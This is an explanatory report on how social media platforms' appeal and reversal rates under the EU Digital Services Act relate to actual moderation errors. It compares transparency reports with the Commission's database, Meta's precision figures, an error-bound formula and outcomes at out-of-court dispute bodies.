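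In April 2026, TikTok (2026) cited the low share of removed videos that it restored, "fewer than 5%", as data about the accuracy of its moderation. That figure is a share of all removed videos, most of which probably nobody appealed, while the 46.2% reversal rate in the EU is a share of decided appeals. Both figures could be right even if TikTok counted the same decisions in each.

The global figures on reinstated videos also leave out account bans. TikTok removed 86.3 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026 and took action on another 25.8 million that it suspected belonged to children under 13, according to B360 Nepal's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If an adult whom TikTok mistook for a child won an appeal, the restored account would not be counted among the 8.8 million reinstated videos.

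Meta's reports now cover longer periods, while the EU is demanding more detail. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) covers a single quarter, but its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) covers half a year. A brief surge in mistakes, such as the one a bug caused in late 2025, is easier to miss in a six-month total. The EU template's monthly figures would make such a surge easier to spot, at least if it affected users in the EU.

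### Two official records that disagree

Platforms send a statement of reasons for each decision to the European Commission's public database and publish totals in the twice-yearly reports. The totals should roughly match the database.

In their May 2026 study, Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports for the second half of 2025 with about 630 million statements that eight social media platforms had sent to the database. For each source, the table gives the number of decisions made under the platforms' own terms and the appeal rate based on that number.

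| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the report | Appeal rate, database | Appeal rate, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| YouTube, including ads | 49.2 million | 78.2 million | 14.3% | 9.0% |
| X | None | 20.9 million | — | 3.0% |

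The sources agree well for Facebook and Instagram. TikTok's appeal rate is about 50% higher if it is based on the database, and using only the 112 million removals in TikTok's announcement would raise it to about 14%. Any ranking of platforms by how often users appeal therefore depends heavily on which count of decisions the author uses.

The gap between YouTube's report and the database comes almost entirely from user content. The report lists about 30 million decisions on users' videos, comments and channels, but the database has only about 170,000. The figures for ads nearly match. Two smaller platforms have similar gaps. Snapchat reported 19.8 million decisions but submitted 690,000 statements about them, and LinkedIn reported 4 million and submitted 150,000.

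For decisions that followed reports of illegal content, Snapchat's discrepancy is reversed, with far more decisions in the database (about 1.76 million) than in its own report (2,961). This suggests that Snapchat categorized decisions differently in the two sources, so some of its "missing" statements may just be in the wrong category.

X sends the database statements only about illegal content, so none of its 20.9 million decisions under its own terms appear there. In nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements, X classified the content as synthetic media, meaning content made or altered by software. It classified the content as text in only a few dozen, although X is mainly a text platform. It also marked almost all of the statements as not automated. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and the median statement arrived about a month after the decision.

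X's standard report is much better than its entries in the database, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two. They generally found platforms' reports more complete and consistent than the database, a reason to prefer the reports when calculating appeal rates. But they could not check either source against the platforms' own records, so they would not have noticed a decision missing from both.

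These defects mainly affect the decision counts and appeal rates in the five-platform table. The reversal rates are more reliable because the appeals and their outcomes come from the same file. They still aren't comparable across platforms, since each platform decides what to count as an appeal and no outsider has checked the outcomes.

Data on automation are the least reliable. Facebook and Instagram still marked none of their statements as fully automated, although they described heavy automation in their reports. YouTube reported that its software's recall, the share of violations it finds, was 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for ads. The first figure would mean that the software misses almost every violation in user content, so a mistake or an unusual definition is far more likely.

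Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against the template before a platform can publish it. This would catch simple errors, such as X reporting fewer staff in total than English-speaking staff, but it would not show whether YouTube's recall is really 0.15%, since that is a valid number in the right format.

### What platforms do not report

Readers cannot use the standard reports to calculate how often appeals against automated decisions succeed, because the reports don't show whether a reversed decision was originally automated.

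Meta's old-format report has the same gap. It shows that software made 94% of Facebook's removals for nudity and that 55% of the appeals over nudity succeeded. These figures don't establish that the software caused the high reversal rate. Reversals were much rarer for bullying and for violence and incitement, where people made most of the removals, but only 27% of spam appeals succeeded even though software made nearly all the spam removals. People may also contest the remaining 6% of nudity removals more often than the automated ones.

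Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. This is the share of all automated actions that it reversed by the end of July, whether or not anyone appealed. Even if every reversal followed an appeal, the success rate of appeals would depend on how many of the actions users appealed. It would be 41% if they appealed 10% of them and just under 14% if they appealed 30%. Meta calls the overturn rate only an approximate indicator of accuracy, because some restored posts did break its rules and some wrongly removed posts stay down.

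X's April 2024 report gave separate reversal rates for automated and manual decisions, which shows that platforms can improve their reporting. Platforms already have to tell users whether they used automation in a decision, so they should be able to look this up when a user appeals.

They would also need to record whether a person or software decided each appeal. TikTok's overall reversal rate of 46% could result from people deciding all 15.4 million appeals, or from people deciding 2 million and reversing 60% of them while software decided the rest and reversed 44%. Publishing separate figures for the two groups would not prove that the reviews were careful, but it would show how many users got a human review.

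The reports also count appeals rather than people, so repeat appeals can distort the reversal rates for bans at any platform, as they may have done at X. Platforms could avoid this problem by reporting how many banned accounts had at least one appeal and how many of those were eventually restored.

Independent checks on rejected appeals are rare. In the second half of 2025, users took 14,989 disputes with very large platforms to certified outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal appeals with a reported outcome. Those bodies decided 7,770 disputes, and 85.5% went against the platform, by Maynard's count. For the first half of the year, the Commission put the share at 52% of closed cases over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The later figure covers more platforms, and the two may be based on different definitions of a completed case, so the increase doesn't show that platforms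 got worse at handling appeals.

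## What reversal rates show about wrongful removals

A reversal rate covers only the decisions that users appeal, while an error rate is the share of all removals that were wrong. Most users never appeal, so two platforms with very different error rates can report the same reversal rate.

Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts. Everyone who appeals a wrongful removal wins, and 1% of the users whose posts broke the rules also appeal.

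| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of wrongful removals that users appeal | 10% | 50% |
| Successful appeals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rejected appeals | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Reversal rate | 34.5% | 33.6% |
| Wrongful removals left uncorrected | 45,000 | 5,000 |

Platform A's removals are correct 95% of the time and Platform B's 99%, so Platform A makes five times as many mistakes per removal. Yet both report a reversal rate of about 34%, and users appeal about 1.5% of removals on each. If the platforms defined accuracy as the share of removals not overturned on appeal, both would report 99.5%.

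An outsider who knew what share of wrongful removals users appealed on each platform could estimate how many mistakes each one made. If a platform reversed 5,000 removals, a share of 10% would mean 50,000 mistakes, while 50% would mean 10,000. But a platform can only find that share by checking removals that nobody appealed.

A reversal rate can also change when the number of wrongful removals does not. If twice as many rule-breakers appealed, both platforms' rates would fall to about 21%. If Platform A started rejecting half of its justified appeals, its rate would fall to 17%. Either change could look like an improvement in moderation, although the second would leave another 2,500 posts that broke no rules offline.

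### A minimum number of mistakes

Appeals do show the smallest number of mistakes a platform can have made. If it reversed 5,000 removals because they were wrong, it made at least 5,000 mistakes, however many other users stayed silent. Agarwal and colleagues express this as a formula:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R

R is the number of removals the platform reversed after appeals, and ε (epsilon) is the share of those reversals that did not correct an error. For both platforms in the example, ε is zero and the minimum number of mistakes is 5,000. This is half the true number at Platform B but a tenth at Platform A.

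A reversal does not always correct an error. A reviewer may restore a post by mistake, or the platform may have changed the rule since the removal, as can happen at YouTube. Meta restores content both when it was removed by mistake and "when circumstances change", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

Reversals based on new evidence also count towards ε. If a reviewer restores the history teacher's lesson because of a letter from the school, the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The text box and file uploads that Meta has agreed to offer EU users could therefore increase both reversals and ε.

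Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the formula with a platform that removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 removals and has an error budget of 3%. This means the platform is prepared to get at most 3% of its removals wrong, or 30,000 posts.

| Share of reversals that corrected no error (ε) | Minimum wrongful removals | Did the platform exceed its budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47,000 | Yes |
| 20% | 37,600 | Yes |
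| 36.2% | About 30,000 | Break-even point |
| 50% | 23,500 | Unknown |

The platform could dispute the conclusion only by arguing that more than 36.2% of its reversals did not correct an error. Readers can judge whether such a high share is plausible, so the formula is useful even when nobody has measured ε.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal belongs to one of the million removals, and no removal counts twice.
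- Apart from the share covered by ε, reversals come from reviewers who correctly applied the original rules and standard to the original evidence.
- The platform set its budget before it knew the results, and the budget applies to this particular group of removals.

The paper is theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test the formula on any platform's records.

A platform could start checking before all the appeals have arrived, because later reversals can only raise the minimum. If ε is zero, the platform in the illustration would exceed its budget after about 64% of its 47,000 reversals. A platform that would eventually have 150,000 reversals would exceed the same budget after 20% of them.

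A platform can pass this test and still have exceeded its budget. If it allows appeals against only 2% of its removals, it can never reverse more than 2%, so the test could not detect a breach of a 3% budget. It could also lower R by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

Comparing reversals with the platform's own audit does not solve this, because the comparison can reveal faulty data but not worsening moderation. Suppose experts check a random sample and estimate that between 80,000 and 100,000 of the million removals were wrong. If the platform has reversed 120,000 removals that really were wrong, the audit or the records must be faulty. But if moderation gets worse and the audit correctly measures the decline, the audit's upper limit rises too, and the number of wrongful removals reversed stays below it.

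Outsiders can't yet apply the formula properly, because the DSA requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation was but not to set a target in advance. Some reversals in one report may also be of removals made in the previous period.

Facebook's figures show roughly what such a test might find. In the EU, it removed 23.8 million posts and other ordinary items in the first half of 2025 and reversed about 790,000 of those removals, or 3.3%, after appeals. With a hypothetical error budget of 3%, the break-even ε would be only about 10%. Rule changes, new evidence and mistaken restorations could account for an excess that small, so the conclusion would be much weaker than in the illustration.

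### Meta's 0.1% figure

The claim that Meta wrongly removes less than 0.1% of content comes from a December 2025 announcement. The percentage is a share of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter, which was hundreds of billions of items. Meta removed less than 1% of those items for breaking its rules.

If users posted twice as many holiday photographs and Meta made the same number of mistakes, the percentage of posts it got wrong would fall. Even a very small percentage can affect many people, since 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million posts.

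In the same announcement, Meta acknowledged that about one in ten removals was a mistake. It reported that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

The table puts these figures next to Facebook's results on appeals.

| Measure | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals over ordinary content, Facebook in the EU, first half of 2025 | 35% | Decided appeals |
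| Removals reversed after an appeal, same period | 3.3% | Removals |
| Wrongful removals, Facebook worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | Less than 10% | Removals |
| Wrongful removals, Facebook and Instagram worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | Less than 0.1% | All content produced |

If 10% of Facebook's removals in the EU were also wrong, Facebook would have made about 2.4 million wrongful removals there in the first half of 2025, and appeals corrected at most a third of them. This estimate is rough because Meta's precision figure is global and covers a different period.

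Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure of mistakes than a reversal rate because it doesn't depend on who appeals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label samples of removed content as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample can be fairly small: if reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen removals and found 900 correct, they could estimate precision to within about two percentage points. Facebook's 2.3 million appeals over ordinary content can't give such an estimate, because the users who filed them were not a random sample.

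The people who label Meta's samples apply the company's own rules, so they may repeat an error made in both the first and second decisions. The measurement also covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement against content.

An overall figure also hides differences between rules. Meta removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam from Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 75% precision. Overall precision is 94.5%, although a quarter of the removals for violence are wrong. Applying the overall figure to those 8 million posts would give an estimate of about 440,000 mistakes instead of 2 million. To avoid this problem, Meta estimates mistakes separately for each type of violation and adds them up,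 but when it has too few samples for one type, it uses the precision of a broader group.

By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of removals that were wrongful had therefore fallen from as much as 13% to about 8% on Instagram, but had barely changed on Facebook. Instagram may have improved by raising its threshold for removal, but there is no broad sign that it was missing more violating content, since Meta reported that the amount people saw was stable for most types of violation.

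### Cases reviewed outside the platform

Reviewers outside a company can check whether it applied its rules correctly. Eleven dispute bodies certified under the DSA were operating in September 2026. All were free for users, while platforms paid fees whether they won or lost. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that these fees encourage the bodies to take on more cases instead of improving the quality of their decisions.

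One of the bodies, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, decides whether a platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. If the platform does not supply the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default, without judging whether the platform was right.

The table uses figures from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). The last row shows the lowest and highest results possible if the Centre had examined every dispute it was allowed to consider. The lowest assumes that the platform was right in all the unexamined cases, and the highest assumes that it was wrong in all of them.

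| | Removed content | Account bans |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes the Centre could consider | About 2,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Disputes it examined | Nearly 600 | Fewer than 150 |
| Decisions overturned after examination | 52% | 35% |
| Possible share of wrong decisions among all these disputes | 15% to 86% | 1% to 98% |

The 52% for removed content is therefore not an error rate for all removals. Users with weak cases were probably less likely to go to the Centre, which would raise the figure. Platforms had probably corrected many obvious mistakes through their own appeals, which would lower it. The Centre could examine only the cases for which platforms supplied the content, and those may have differed from the rest. The European Commission also reported 52% for the first half of 2025, but that is a separate figure covering all dispute bodies.

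The figure shows that platforms had failed to correct about 300 removals that an outside reviewer considered wrong. But it can't be used to estimate ε. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, ε concerns appeals that a platform granted without correcting an error, while the Centre found mistakes that platforms had left in place.

The 35% figure for account bans is even less representative. Meta sent the Centre material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but platforms sometimes say they can't find it or send only the text from the user's profile. They have also argued that bans for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules fall outside the dispute system.

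Many of the missing cases may have had no single offending post. Most bans in the disputes the Centre could consider were for breaking account rules, not for posting something like nudity or a scam. Bans over one post are presumably easier for Meta to document, so they may be overrepresented among the cases the Centre examined. The Centre also excluded disputes over hacked accounts, impersonation and child sexual abuse material. Its figures therefore provide little information about some of the most serious mistaken bans, such as those of users Meta accused of child exploitation after hackers took over their accounts.

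Default decisions can make platforms look worse than the evidence supports. A platform that withholds evidence deserves to lose under the Centre's procedure, but the loss does not show that its original decision was wrong. The Centre overturned 59% of the platform decisions it examined, including decisions to leave posts up. Counting default decisions would raise the share to 88%. Default decisions may also have raised the share of disputes that went against very large platforms in the second half of 2025, which was 85.5%.

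Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it examined, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The 74% figure is not the error rate for removals, because it also covers posts that platforms left up after users reported them. In more than 1,000 such cases of possible fraud, the Centre found that 86% of the posts broke the platforms' rules, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud and scam content* (2026). A larger share of these cases would raise the overall figure even if platforms had become no worse at deciding what to remove.

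Users can now let a platform reverse its decision when the Centre first contacts it. Platforms will probably use this to correct their clearest mistakes. If the Centre leaves those cases out of its count, the share of decisions it overturns could fall even though more users get their posts or accounts back.

Appeals Centre Europe also reported that the material Meta shares about account bans had improved somewhat, but gave no figure. It asked Google, which owns YouTube, for more than 850 pieces of content during the year and received two. Outside reviewers therefore can't yet tell whether YouTube's reversal rate is low because its moderation is accurate or because it rejects appeals that should have succeeded.
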